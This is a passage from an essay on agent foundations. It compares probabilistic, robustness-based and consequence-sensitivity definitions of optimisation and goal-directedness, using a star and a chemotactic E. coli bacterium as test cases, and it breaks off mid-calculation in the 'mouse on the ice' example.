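A second baseline is a default distribution, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe as our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act, or if we take some default action. The natural default for a cloud of gas is to evolve under gravity, which turns a sufficiently massive, cold and dense cloud into stars. If we were 99% sure that such a cloud would form a star, that outcome would score only about 0.01 bits.

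That looks like the right answer, but it depends on including gravity in the baseline, and we need a reason to do that. Yudkowsky describes the baseline as the probability of the event "in the absence of optimization". To apply this to the star, we must already have decided that gravity isn't optimising anything, which is close to what we wanted to find out by using the test.

Putting all of physics in the baseline would avoid that decision, but would leave nothing for any system to add. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* uses the example of an asteroid whose path astronomers can predict years ahead to question how improbable its collision was. The essay then applies the same reasoning to Elon Musk. Many readers would call him a powerful optimiser, yet a good enough predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded. A bacterium's receptors are also physical, so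 if the baseline includes everything they do, the cell's climb up the gradient is as expected as the collapse of the cloud, and both score zero.

Another way to construct a baseline is to remove the star and leave everything else in place. Its planets would freeze, so the star makes "the planets are warm" much more likely than it would otherwise be, and it passes the test again.

The third baseline keeps the system but randomises its actions. Yudkowsky mentions a version that asks how good a plan is compared with all the other possible plans. For a star, we first have to say what its actions are. If we randomise the position of every particle, we are back at the first baseline. We might say instead that the core acts on the rest of the star by fusing hydrogen, and randomise the rate of fusion. The star would then swell or shrink, so the core would get credit for keeping the star's size steady.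 But the weight of the outer layers is just as necessary for a steady size, so we could randomise that instead and credit the outer layers. The physics doesn't favour either choice, so this baseline has no definite value until someone specifies which part of the star acts.

### The bacterium and its blind copy

The three baselines also give the bacterium very different scores. If the baseline is a uniform distribution over positions in a chamber, a cell that ends up in the tenth with the most attractant scores about 3.3 bits. A dead cell carried there by a current would score the same.

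The default distribution is less helpful than it sounds, because a cell that "does nothing" doesn't swim. Collisions with water molecules would move it only about ten micrometres in 100 seconds. Suppose food is 200 micrometres away. At the speeds and run lengths given earlier, a cell that swims and tumbles blindly has roughly a one in five chance of being at least that far up the gradient after 100 seconds. A cell that doesn't swim has essentially no chance, so the blind swimmer scores hundreds of bits when it succeeds, just for having a motor.

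To isolate the effect of steering, we need to compare the cell with one that swims just as fast and tumbles just as often, but whose receptors don't affect its tumbling. The mutant without CheR is close to this, but removing the enzyme may change how often the cell tumbles as well as when. An ideal baseline would shuffle the timing of a normal cell's tumbles.

Now divide a cell's path into 100 equal steps, each long enough that the direction of one tells us nothing about the next. The blind copy goes up the gradient on each step with probability 1/2. The chance that it goes up on 60 or more of the 100 steps is

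$$\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,2^{-100} \approx 0.028.$$

A cell that goes up on exactly 60 steps therefore scores $-\log_2 0.028$, or about 5.1 bits. If its receptors raise the chance of an upward step to 60%, it will do at least this well slightly more than half the time.

Five bits from a single cell is weak evidence, because about one blind cell in 35 would do as well. The score rises as we collect more data. Ten independent cells that each take 60 upward steps score about 51 bits in total. One cell that goes up on 600 of 1,000 steps scores about 33 bits, although its policy is the same as before. The score therefore describes a record of behaviour, so to compare two systems fairly we need to watch them for similar lengths of time.

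The 33 bits are close to the 29 bits that a goal with 60% accuracy saved on a record of 1,000 choices. This is because both numbers grow by about $1 - H(q)$ bits per step on a long record in which a fraction $q$ of the steps go up, with $q$ above one half. The earlier calculation used a fair coin as its baseline, so the saving in description length also depended on the choice of baseline.

We could also randomise the cell's whole policy, not just its tumbles. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) scores a system as $-\log_2 q$, where the system does as well as a random pick from the best fraction $q$ of all policies. The post leaves the distribution over policies open, but suggests one that gives simple policies more weight. Under that distribution, a rule as short as "tumble less when attractant has been rising" would come up fairly often, so the bacterium wouldn't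 score very highly for following it. The cell scored low on Kosoy's measure for much the same reason. Comparing the cell with its blind copy gives it more credit, because that comparison counts everything that the link between receptors and tumbling achieves, however simple the link is.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued against a family of definitions that compare a system with a baseline. Under these definitions, as he describes them, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system didn't exist or were randomly scrambled.

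His first counterexample is a bottle cap. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the cap makes "the water is in the bottle" more likely, but hardly anyone would say that the cap is trying to keep the water there. It still scores very high on the uniform baseline. If a half-litre bottle stands in a room of 50,000 litres, that baseline gives each water molecule one chance in 100,000 of being in the bottle, which is worth about 17 bits for each of the bottle's roughly $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ molecules.

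Yudkowsky can exclude the cap by adding a condition. He says we don't need to describe a coin that always lands heads as *wanting* to land heads, because "it always lands heads" already describes its behaviour. Similarly, "it is a rigid disc that water can't get through" is enough to describe the cap. But this condition is separate from the comparison with chance, and it doesn't obviously help with Filan's second case.

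The second case is a person's liver. If it stopped working, the person couldn't earn money, so the liver makes a high bank balance much more likely. Unlike a bottle cap, a liver is too complicated for a short mechanical description to be adequate, but it would still be absurd to say that it is pursuing money. Using a liver that behaves randomly as the baseline, instead of no liver, doesn't help, because a liver that released chemicals at random would also ruin the person's finances.

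Alex Flint replied to both cases in *The ground of optimization* (2020), using a definition that depends on whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance. In the bottle cap case, he argues that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the system never moves from a larger set of arrangements into a smaller one. He adds that if we put a single molecule outside, nothing tends to bring it back.

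A commenter on Flint's essay objected that the first point depends on how Flint chose the starting arrangements. If he had included those with water outside the bottle, the target would be smaller than the starting set. The commenter imagined a special cap that lets molecules in but not out, which would gradually collect all the water in the room. The objection seems right, and it shows that the case against an ordinary cap depends on Flint's second point, that the cap doesn't bring the water back, whichever starting arrangements we choose.

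Flint's reply about the liver is more radical. He accepts that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, but he denies that we can generally pick out one part of such a system as the optimiser. Asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting", or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion.

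This solves the problem of the liver by dropping the question that raised it. Accepting it fully also means we can no longer ask whether the bacterium makes food more likely, only whether the bacterium and its chamber together do. Flint doesn't go quite that far. He says that systems differ in how clearly they divide into something that acts and something it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, but a growing tree doesn't. The teleological test seems to need systems that divide clearly.

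A bacterium's flagellar motors pose the same problem as the liver. The cell would never reach the food without them, so each motor makes reaching the food more likely, but we don't say that a motor is looking for food. Comparing with a baseline shows that a part matters to the outcome, but many parts matter to any outcome, and most of them don't steer toward it.

Filan later found that the comparison can fail in the other direction too. He adapted a type of example named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person decides to do something that a hidden backup would have made them do anyway. The same problem arises for a bacterium if an experimenter watches it swim up a gradient, ready to carry it to the top if it fails to get there. Suppose the cell gets there without help. A blind cell would also have ended up at the top, so $P(O \mid \pi)$ and $P_0(O)$ are both 1 and the cell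 gets no credit, even though its receptors and motors worked exactly as they would have without the experimenter. To give the right answer, the baseline would have to leave out the experimenter as well as the steering, but we know to leave out the experimenter only because we already know what was steering.

### Entropy as a goal

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system tends to rise. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can see of the system. A physicist can predict, without watching a star or knowing how stars work, that the star and its surroundings together will move towards higher entropy. So requiring the outcome to be stated in advance doesn't rule out the star.

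Flint counts the whole universe as at most an extremely weak optimising system, even though we could describe it as starting from any arrangement of matter and energy and heading for a target, the arrangements with maximum entropy. His reason is that this target includes almost all the possible arrangements. If we picked one at random, we would almost certainly get a nearly uniform gas. Only rare arrangements, which contain things like stars and galaxies, fall outside the target.

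The commenter who raised the one-way cap also disagreed here, arguing that a system that gets nearly everything into the target is a *strong* optimiser. The commenter thought the test should be whether the system moves from a larger set of arrangements to a smaller one, however much smaller it is.

Flint is right if we measure in bits. If the target covers nearly all the arrangements, then $-\log_2 P_0(O)$ is nearly 0, however reliably the system reaches it. The commenter's definition of a reliable tendency is good, but reliability concerns only $P(O \mid \pi)$, and the test compares that with $P_0(O)$.

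However, Flint's answer relies on treating all arrangements as equally likely, the same baseline that gave the star $6 \times 10^{58}$ bits. Someone who uses this baseline to dismiss rising entropy needs a reason to switch to a different one to dismiss the star. If the baseline is instead that things stay as they are now, rising entropy becomes a surprising achievement. Including the known laws of physics in the baseline rules out both, since those laws predict the star and the rise in entropy. But it also rules out the bacterium, unless we leave the link between its receptors and its tumbling out of the baseline.

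Rising entropy can't distinguish a bacterium from a star, because both produce it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that might be in either of two positions. Forcing it into the one we want requires moving at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, for example into a photon of waste heat. Steering something we care about therefore means pushing disorder into things we don't care about. A swimming bacterium does this continuously as it warms the water, but we don't think of warming the water as the purpose of its swimming.

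### Where to draw the line

The blind copy gave the most sensible answer for the bacterium because it changed only one thing. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted by a commenter on *Optimisation Measures*, explains why this is hard to do in general. In its example, taken from Yudkowsky, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive but not which turns they will take. A suitable baseline would have the friend turn at random at each junction. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the friend drives like that, so to use this baseline he has to forget that the friend is steering toward the airport while remembering everything else about cars and streets.

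The essay suggests that any general procedure for this would probably need an "agency detector" at some point, because we have to identify the agent's boundary before we can selectively forget the agent. If so, comparison with chance is a good way to check a suspected agent, but it doesn't help much in finding one.

We have to draw a boundary between what acts and what it acts on before we can judge whether an outcome is more likely than chance. For *E. coli*, we can do this without much controversy. The cell has a membrane, and biologists can cut the link between its receptors and its motors without stopping it from swimming. A star also has a surface, but the surface doesn't tell us whether the core acts on the outer layers or the outer layers act on the core.

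## Reaching the same outcome after disturbances

We can also test for steering by disturbing a system. If we push it off course and it still reaches the same outcome from many different starting points, we can't attribute that outcome to where it started. Flint applied this test of *robustness to disturbance* to the bottle cap, which does nothing to bring back an escaped molecule.

The idea is much older than agent foundations. Engineers, biologists and philosophers worked on it from the 1940s onwards, hoping to define purpose without mentioning minds. They soon encountered a counterexample similar to the star, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

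### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between the current state of affairs and another.

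Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as heading for a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't because, although someone designed it for a purpose, its movement has no final condition. The paper reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the system corrects what it does next according to how far it still is from the goal.

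Feedback can also make a system miss its goal if each correction overshoots by more than the last, because the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to what happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

They classed an amoeba's movement towards a source as feedback without prediction, because the amoeba follows the source but doesn't anticipate where it is going. *E. coli* fits this category less well because, although attractant molecules reach it from the place it is heading for, it never registers how far it still has to go. It detects only whether conditions have improved over the past few seconds.

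A star is not purposeful on this definition, because its steady state is not a correlation with any other object. The definition also excludes a body that keeps its own temperature steady, although later writers treated this as a standard case of purposeful behavior.

### Matching the response to the circumstances

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) replaced signals and errors with a pattern of possible events, which he called *directive correlation*. It has four parts:

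1. An earlier circumstance $c$, which could have taken other values. Sommerhoff called it the coenetic variable.
2. The state of the surroundings $e$ a little later, which depends on $c$.
3. The system's response $r$ at that same later time, which also depends on $c$.
4. The outcome $G$, later still, which follows if the response suits the surroundings.

Write $r(c)$ and $e(c)$ for the response and the surroundings that a given $c$ produces. The two are directively correlated if, over some range of values of $c$, matched pairs lead to $G$ and mismatched pairs don't:

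$$\big(r(c),\, e(c')\big) \text{ leads to } G \iff c = c'.$$

For a bacterium, let $c$ be the end of the chamber at which an experimenter releases attractant, $e$ the gradient around the cell, $r$ the cell's movement, and $G$ being in the richer half of the chamber some minutes later. Suppose we recorded a cell's movements while the attractant was on the left, then made it repeat them exactly with the attractant on the right. It would probably end up in the poorer half. Chemotaxis only makes reaching the richer half more likely, so "leads to" here has to mean "makes likely". Nuclear weapons fail this test, because mismatched pairs lead to the outcome too.

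R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), called behaviour *plastic* if it reaches the goal under many different conditions, and he asked how we come to know what those conditions are. If we work them out from the mechanism, we can explain the behaviour without mentioning a goal. But if we have often seen an animal get to its food in spite of obstacles, we can predict that it will get past a new one even if we don't know the mechanism. Astronomers use physics to work out that a star will recover from being squeezed, so on Braithwaite's view a goal would add little to their explanation.

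The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* quotes the biologist E. S. Russell's rules for what he called directive activity. One is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". Another is that action normally stops once the goal is reached. Neither of our examples fits this second rule, since a star keeps shining and a bacterium at the top of a gradient keeps running and tumbling.

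Ernest Nagel combined several of these ideas in an account that many later writers start from. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Nagel thought a goal-directed system had both *plasticity* and *persistence*. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps moving toward the goal despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%.

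Later writers define persistence and plasticity in slightly different ways. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea define persistence as returning to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity as finding that path from different starting points. A marble in a bowl can do both. Fulda's definition of plasticity in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* is stricter. The system must change course to allow for a disturbance, and the test is whether it would have done something else if the goal had required it. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left.

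### The basin and the target

*The ground of optimization* starts from physics but reaches nearly the same idea. Flint defines an *optimizing system* by two sets of states, a large *basin of attraction* and a much smaller *target set*. The system tends to move from anywhere in the basin into the target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It begins with a guess $x$ and keeps moving it a little way down the slope of the function $(x^2-2)^2$:

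$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2 - 2).$$

If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer.

The basin is much smaller than the one Flint describes, which contains every number the computer can represent. The program goes to $-\sqrt{2}$ if it starts at −1 and never moves if it starts at 0. If it starts at any number above about 22, each correction overshoots by more than the last, the failure that Rosenblueth and colleagues described.

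Billiard balls in motion aren't an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push puts it in.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Flint's essay, pointed out that the mention of disturbances in his definition is redundant. A disturbance moves the system to another state, and if that state is still in the basin, the system will head for the target from there. Without the mention of disturbances, the definition describes what mathematicians call an *attractor*, a set of states towards which a system tends from a wider set.

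Many things have attractors. One reader observed that a metal bar would count as an optimizing system, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. Another asked about a galaxy with a large black hole in the middle. Flint agreed that the galaxy would count, and said he therefore did not yet have a very good definition of agency.

### How a star recovers

A star qualifies as well. To see how it recovers from a disturbance, take the equation of hydrostatic equilibrium, multiply both sides by $4\pi r^3$ and integrate from the centre to the surface. The right-hand side becomes the star's gravitational energy $\Omega$, which is negative because pulling the layers apart would take work. The left-hand side becomes $-3\int P\,dV$, where $V$ is volume. In an ordinary hot gas, the pressure is two thirds of the thermal energy per unit of volume, so this equals $-2K$, where $K$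 is the star's total thermal energy. Therefore

$$2K + \Omega = 0, \qquad E = K + \Omega = -K.$$

This is the virial theorem. Since the total energy $E$ is minus the thermal energy, a star that gains energy gets *cooler*.

Suppose fusion briefly produces a surplus of energy $Q$ that doesn't escape from the surface. The star's layers expand, and lifting them against gravity takes $2Q$. Half comes from the surplus and half from the star's own heat.

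The theorem describes the star as a whole, but the core of a star like the Sun responds in the same way. As the core cools, fusion slows down. The rate varies roughly as a power of the temperature, and the exponent is large:

| Reaction | Approximate exponent | Effect of cooling by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fusion by the proton–proton chain, as in the Sun | 4 | 4% slower |
| Hydrogen fusion by the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen cycle, in heavier stars | 16 to 20 | 15 to 18% slower |
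| Helium fusion, in older stars | 40 | 33% slower |

A slight cooling therefore removes the surplus. If fusion falls short instead, the star contracts, heats up and fuses faster. This is negative feedback, and it also fits the four parts of Sommerhoff's scheme. The disturbance to the core is $c$, the surplus or shortage of heat is $e$, the expansion or contraction is $r$, and the return to a steady output is $G$. Too little expansion would leave the core too hot, and too much would leave it too cool.

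A star can correct disturbances only within limits. In the core of an old star of about the Sun's mass, gravity has packed the electrons so tightly that the pressure comes mostly from a quantum effect that depends on density and hardly at all on temperature. Physicists call such matter *degenerate*. When helium starts to fuse there, the extra heat raises the temperature without making the core expand and cool. Fusion then speeds up and heats the core further. This runaway, called the helium flash, ends only when the core is hot enough for ordinary gas pressure to dominate again.

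A white dwarf, the degenerate remnant that such a star eventually leaves behind, may not recover from a disturbance. If it gains enough matter to ignite its carbon, the explosion can destroy it. This fits Flint's description of an optimizing system that "dies" when it leaves its basin of attraction.

Even an undisturbed star runs out of fuel. Flint suggests stating how long the tendency has to last, since every system of this kind eventually runs down. For the Sun's steady burning of hydrogen, that period is about ten billion years.

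### How a bacterium recovers

If an experimenter turns a swimming bacterium around or moves it to another part of the gradient, it will soon drift up the gradient again.

Attractant suppresses tumbling, so a cell that reached a rich region might stop tumbling and fail to detect anything richer. To avoid this, the cell has to return to its normal tumbling rate at the new concentration, a process biologists call *adaptation*.

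Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, asked whether adaptation depends on having just the right amount of each protein. In a simplified form of their model, the enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors at a constant rate $V_R$. A second enzyme, CheB, removes them, but only from receptors that are active, meaning that they are stimulating CheA and so causing tumbles. Its rate $V_B(A)$ therefore depends only on the total activity $A$. The number of methyl groups $m$ changes according to

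$$\frac{dm}{dt} = V_R - V_B(A).$$

Extra attractant lowers $A$, so CheB removes fewer groups and $m$ rises. This pushes $A$ back up, and $m$ stops changing only when $V_B(A) = V_R$. That condition doesn't include the attractant concentration, so $A$ returns to the same value at any concentration. In the full model, Barkai and Leibler changed all the biochemical parameters at random by a factor of two, and over 80% of the resulting networks still came within 15% of perfect adaptation.

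Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested the prediction on real cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999). They made *E. coli* produce CheR at about half to about fifty times the normal level, then added aspartate and measured how often the cells tumbled. The cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt both varied greatly with the amount of CheR. But the cells returned to their usual rate, whatever it was, to within measurement error.

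The equation explains both results. More CheR means a larger $V_R$ and so a higher resting activity, but the activity still returns to that level once the cell has adapted to the aspartate. With no CheR, $V_R$ is zero, and the activity falls until the cell hardly ever tumbles. A mutant without CheR is therefore outside the range in which adaptation works, much as a degenerate core is outside the range in which a star can regulate itself.

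This robustness is impressive because the tumbling rate stays the same despite a large change to the cell's own machinery, not just to its surroundings. But hardly anyone would call a fixed tumbling rate the cell's goal, and by itself it looks much like a star's steady output. It matters because it lets the cell keep climbing at very different concentrations.

Disturbances can also help us find out which outcome a system is reaching. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth over the day. Biologists can use artificial light to show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant. But the plankton probably benefit from something that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators. In the evolution experiment, MeAsp separated attractant from food in the same way.

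### Requiring independent variables

A star passes the simple version of the test, so excluding it requires a further condition. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added one meant to exclude the marble in the bowl. Okasha calls it "somewhat obscure", but roughly it requires the quantities that compensate for each other to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow them to occur in any combination and it takes a special arrangement to make them match.

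A pendulum fails this condition because its bob can't be displaced without a force pulling it back. If we push the bob a small distance $x$ to one side, gravity pulls it back with a force of $-mgx/\ell$, where $m$ is the mass of the bob, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\ell$ the length of the pendulum. The regulation of water in the blood meets the condition, because it is physically possible for someone to have too much water in their blood and kidneys that fail to remove it.

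The bacterium passes too. In the same gradient, ordinary cells adjust their tumbling and mutants without CheR don't, so the gradient alone doesn't determine the response. A star seems to fail for the same reason as the pendulum. For a given amount of surplus heat, gravity and the behaviour of hot gas determine how far the layers expand.

However, the laws of nature also allow surplus heat without expansion, as in a degenerate core. Nagel could reply that a degenerate core is a different system from an ordinary one, but a mutant is also a different system from an ordinary cell. If we hold the cell's chemistry fixed, its recent surroundings determine the odds of a tumble just as firmly as the heat determines the expansion. Whether two quantities are independent depends on what we hold fixed, and the condition gives no reason to hold the star's gas pressure fixed but not the bacterium's enzymes.

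The best defence of the condition may be that removing one small part of a bacterium can break the link while leaving nearly everything else working. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, built a measure of self-regulation around a part of this kind, a controller. The measure compares the variation that passes from a disturbance through the controller to the regulated quantity with the variation that would get through without a controller. For adaptation, we can take the controller to be CheR and CheB, but for a star we would again have to choose between the core and the outer layers.

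The biologist Ernst Mayr would exclude the star for a different reason. According to Okasha, Mayr held that a process is goal-directed only if an evolved program guides it, by which he mainly meant instructions in DNA. A star has no such program, whereas a bacterium that swims towards oxygen does. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but doesn't seem goal-directed. Okasha thinks Mayr relied too much on the notion of a genetic program.

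Babcock and McShea see no need to exclude such cases. They consider a rock falling down a well to be minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. But they think it lacks agency, which requires larger structures inside a system to direct smaller ones, as a bacterium controls its flagellum. They accept that hurricanes therefore have some agency. By the same reasoning, a star should have some too, because its own gravity directs its layers.

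They also conclude that a bacterium has more agency outside a gradient than in one, because nothing outside the cell is then directing it. The teleological test gives the opposite result, since the cell raises its chance of finding food only when it has a gradient to follow. They may well be describing something real, such as independence from one's surroundings, but the test doesn't measure that.

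### The ball, the valley and the robot

Flint prefers to treat optimization as a matter of degree rather than draw a sharp line. In *The ground of optimization*, he compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with the same ball and valley plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball there. Without the robot, the ball still reaches the bottom if we change its position or speed, but a barrier would stop it, and it wouldn't roll if we turned it into a cube. A capable robot would lift the ball over the barrier. The system with the robot is robust to more kinds of disturbance, so Flint counts it as optimizing more strongly.

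Flint suggests measuring robustness by the number of dimensions along which we can disturb the system and by how large a disturbance it can absorb. Taken literally, this measure would make the star far more robust than any bacterium. We could change the position or speed of any one of its $10^{57}$ particles, or of a great many at once, and it would settle down as before. One of Flint's readers noticed a more general problem. We can add any number of dummy variables to the description of a system, along with a rule that resets them to zero at every step, and the system will seem to recover from disturbances in all of them.

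Counting *kinds* of obstacle works better, although we then have to decide what counts as a kind. By this measure, the bacterium falls between the ball and the robot. A cell that swims into a small obstacle will keep trying new headings and probably get past. A long dead end would delay it, because getting out would mean swimming away from the attractant for a long time.

The star meets this criterion less well than the bacterium. If a neighbouring star strips away some of its gas, the star settles into a new equilibrium with a different size and brightness. This counts as the same outcome only if we describe the outcome as broadly as "in equilibrium".

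Flint's other suggestion is *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target that it pursues just as robustly. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it take the ball to the top of the valley instead of the bottom. For a ball on its own, there is usually no microscopic change that would make it roll to a different place. Flint puts a tree between the two, because we would have to alter the DNA in all its cells at once to make it grow leaves of a different shape.

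In *Guiding Bacteria with Small Molecules and RNA* (2007), Shana Topp and Justin Gallivan put one of the chemotaxis genes of *E. coli* under the control of an RNA switch that responds to theophylline, a relative of caffeine. Ordinary cells don't follow theophylline, but the altered cells moved towards it and gathered there. After this small change, the cells used their existing motors and flagella to reach a new place.

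Changing the brightness at which a star settles takes far more. The brightness of a star like the Sun rises roughly as the 3.5th power of its mass, so making the Sun 1% brighter would require adding about 0.3% to its mass, or nearly a thousand times the mass of the Earth. We could not get the same effect by altering a small part of the Sun.

Retargetability therefore separates the two systems more clearly than independence does. It also gives some sense to one of Fulda's counterfactuals, that if the goal had been different, the system would have done something different. We can change a bacterium's goal by changing a stretch of DNA, whereas changing a star's would require replacing a good part of the star.

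Retargetability isn't the same as agency, and Flint says only that it may point towards something similar. A marble on a track with a switch is retargetable, because flicking the switch sends it to a different place just as reliably, but most of us wouldn't call the marble or the track an agent. An agent that guarded its goals against tampering would be harder to retarget, but that doesn't seem to make it less of an agent. Retargetability may show mainly that a system keeps what selects its outcome separate from what brings it about, which is true of robots and bacteria but also of railway points.

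### Steering without knowing which world it is

Kosoy objected that Flint's definition leaves out learning. In her review, she describes agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any world in a whole class towards an outcome, rather than just one particular world, without knowing in advance which of them it is in.

In the notation of the teleological test, a single policy $\pi$ must satisfy

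$$P_w(O \mid \pi) > P_{0,w}(O) \quad \text{for every world } w \text{ in the class } W.$$

The policy has to be the same for every $w$. It can't have the right answer for one world built in, so it has to pick up what it needs on the way. Kosoy points to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which turns the same idea into a score by averaging over all computable environments:

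$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward that the policy earns in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simpler environments count for more.

*E. coli* meets the inequality for a modest class of worlds. A cell that always swam left would do well in a chamber with attractant on the left and badly in its mirror image. A normal cell does better than chance in both, and across a wide range of concentrations. Its performance is reduced because it has no advance information about where the attractant is, so many of its runs go the wrong way.

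But a ball also meets the inequality. It rolls to the bottom of a valley when released on either side, even though it has no advance information about which side that will be. A star likewise settles into equilibrium from many different clouds of gas. To exclude balls and stars, Kosoy needs the other half of her definition, which requires learning. A ball doesn't get better at reaching the bottom with repeated rolls, and a star doesn't get better at recovering from repeated squeezes.

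Requiring learning probably excludes the bacterium as well. Its memory lasts only a few seconds, so even after an hour in the same chamber it hasn't learned where the attractant is, and it never finds out whether the attractant is food. Kosoy herself uses bacteria as an example of optimization without learning. She says that if we don't require learning, we have to count pandemics among the risks from optimization, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming as well.

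One could count the bacterium as an agent by saying that its lineage learned. The lineage that regained chemotaxis in the laboratory did improve through experience of a sort, but this took many generations, and no single cell got better at climbing chemical gradients.

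## Whether the behaviour depends on its consequences

To test robustness, we push a system off course without changing the effects of its actions. We can also leave the system alone and change what its actions lead to. A commuter who takes a bus because it gets her to work will stop taking it if the route no longer goes there. A marble would roll to the bottom of a bowl whether we wired that spot to a lamp, an alarm or nothing, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what reaching the bottom leads to.

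Kosoy's requirement took one policy and asked whether it worked in a whole class of worlds. *Sensitivity to consequences* concerns whether the system would have had a different policy in a different world. If $\pi_w$ is the policy that the system has in world $w$, the system is sensitive to consequences when

$$\pi_w \neq \pi_{w'}$$

for some pair of worlds that differ only in what its actions bring about. Retargetability is different, because there someone alters the system itself. The respondent who proposed the teleological test seems to have wanted something like this sensitivity when they asked for actions that vary between possible universes.

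### Wright's analysis of purpose

The philosopher Larry Wright built an account of purpose on this idea in the 1970s, most fully in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). On his analysis, a system S does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A cat scratches at the door for the sake of getting out if scratching usually makes someone open the door and the cat scratches for that reason. The second condition distinguishes the cat from a star. A star's light tends to warm its planets, but that isn't why the star shines, so it doesn't shine for the sake of warming them.

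The second condition may seem to let a later event cause an earlier one. Wright avoids this by explaining the behaviour by its tendency to produce the result, not by the result itself. The cat scratches at the door because scratching has worked before, which remains true even if nobody opens it this time.

Wright treated biological functions in nearly the same way. *Functional explanation* describes his 1973 analysis, in which an item's function is F if the item is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because hearts thump, so only pumping is a function.

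Christopher Boorse replied in *Wright on Functions* (1976) that a thing can persist because of an effect that is plainly not its purpose. In one of his examples, a hornet in a woodshed frightens a farmer so much that he never goes in to kill it, but frightening farmers isn't what the hornet is for. In another, a scientist notices gas leaking from a broken hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it, so the leak continues. In a third, a man's obesity keeps him from exercising, which keeps him obese.

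Mark Bedau's *Where's the Good in Teleology?* (1992) gives a counterexample that involves no living thing. A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock, and the backwash the stick creates pins it there. As long as the stick is pinned, it keeps creating the backwash. Creating the backwash therefore tends to keep the stick in place, and the stick creates it because doing so keeps it in place. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but hardly anyone would say that the stick has a purpose.

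A star satisfies Wright's analysis in the same way. Steady fusion tends to keep the star's core temperature steady, and fusion remains steady because the temperature does. So under Wright's analysis, a star does not shine for the sake of its planets, but it does seem to fuse hydrogen for the sake of a steady temperature.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that what such systems lack is value. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls as any other marble would, but its rolling benefits the animal, so it seems right to say that the organ has a function. Water flowing into a bath keeps the vortex over the plughole going, but this isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. This may well be the right account of purpose, but using it here would mean first deciding which things have interests, and Bedau grants that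 explaining why plants have them and solar systems don't would require a theory of value.

Another repair tightens the meaning of "because". *"Why" Functions* (1987), a doctoral dissertation, proposes that Wright's causal condition can hold when something selects an item from several options for having the consequence in question. The stick may meet even this condition, because a stream carrying many sticks sorts them, keeping the ones that create the right backwash while the others float on. Some philosophers therefore require the item to belong to a line of copies in which the effects of earlier members explain why later members exist. This excludes the stick but still includes hearts. Bedau has a counterexample to this as well, a population of crystals that undergoes natural selection in a lifeless world where, he thinks, nothing has a function.

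### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. An experiment can therefore test whether a system acts because of the consequences, by changing the effects of its actions and checking whether its policy changes. The researchers wanted a way to find the agents in a causal diagram without assuming in advance where they were.

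Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right is therefore worth

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

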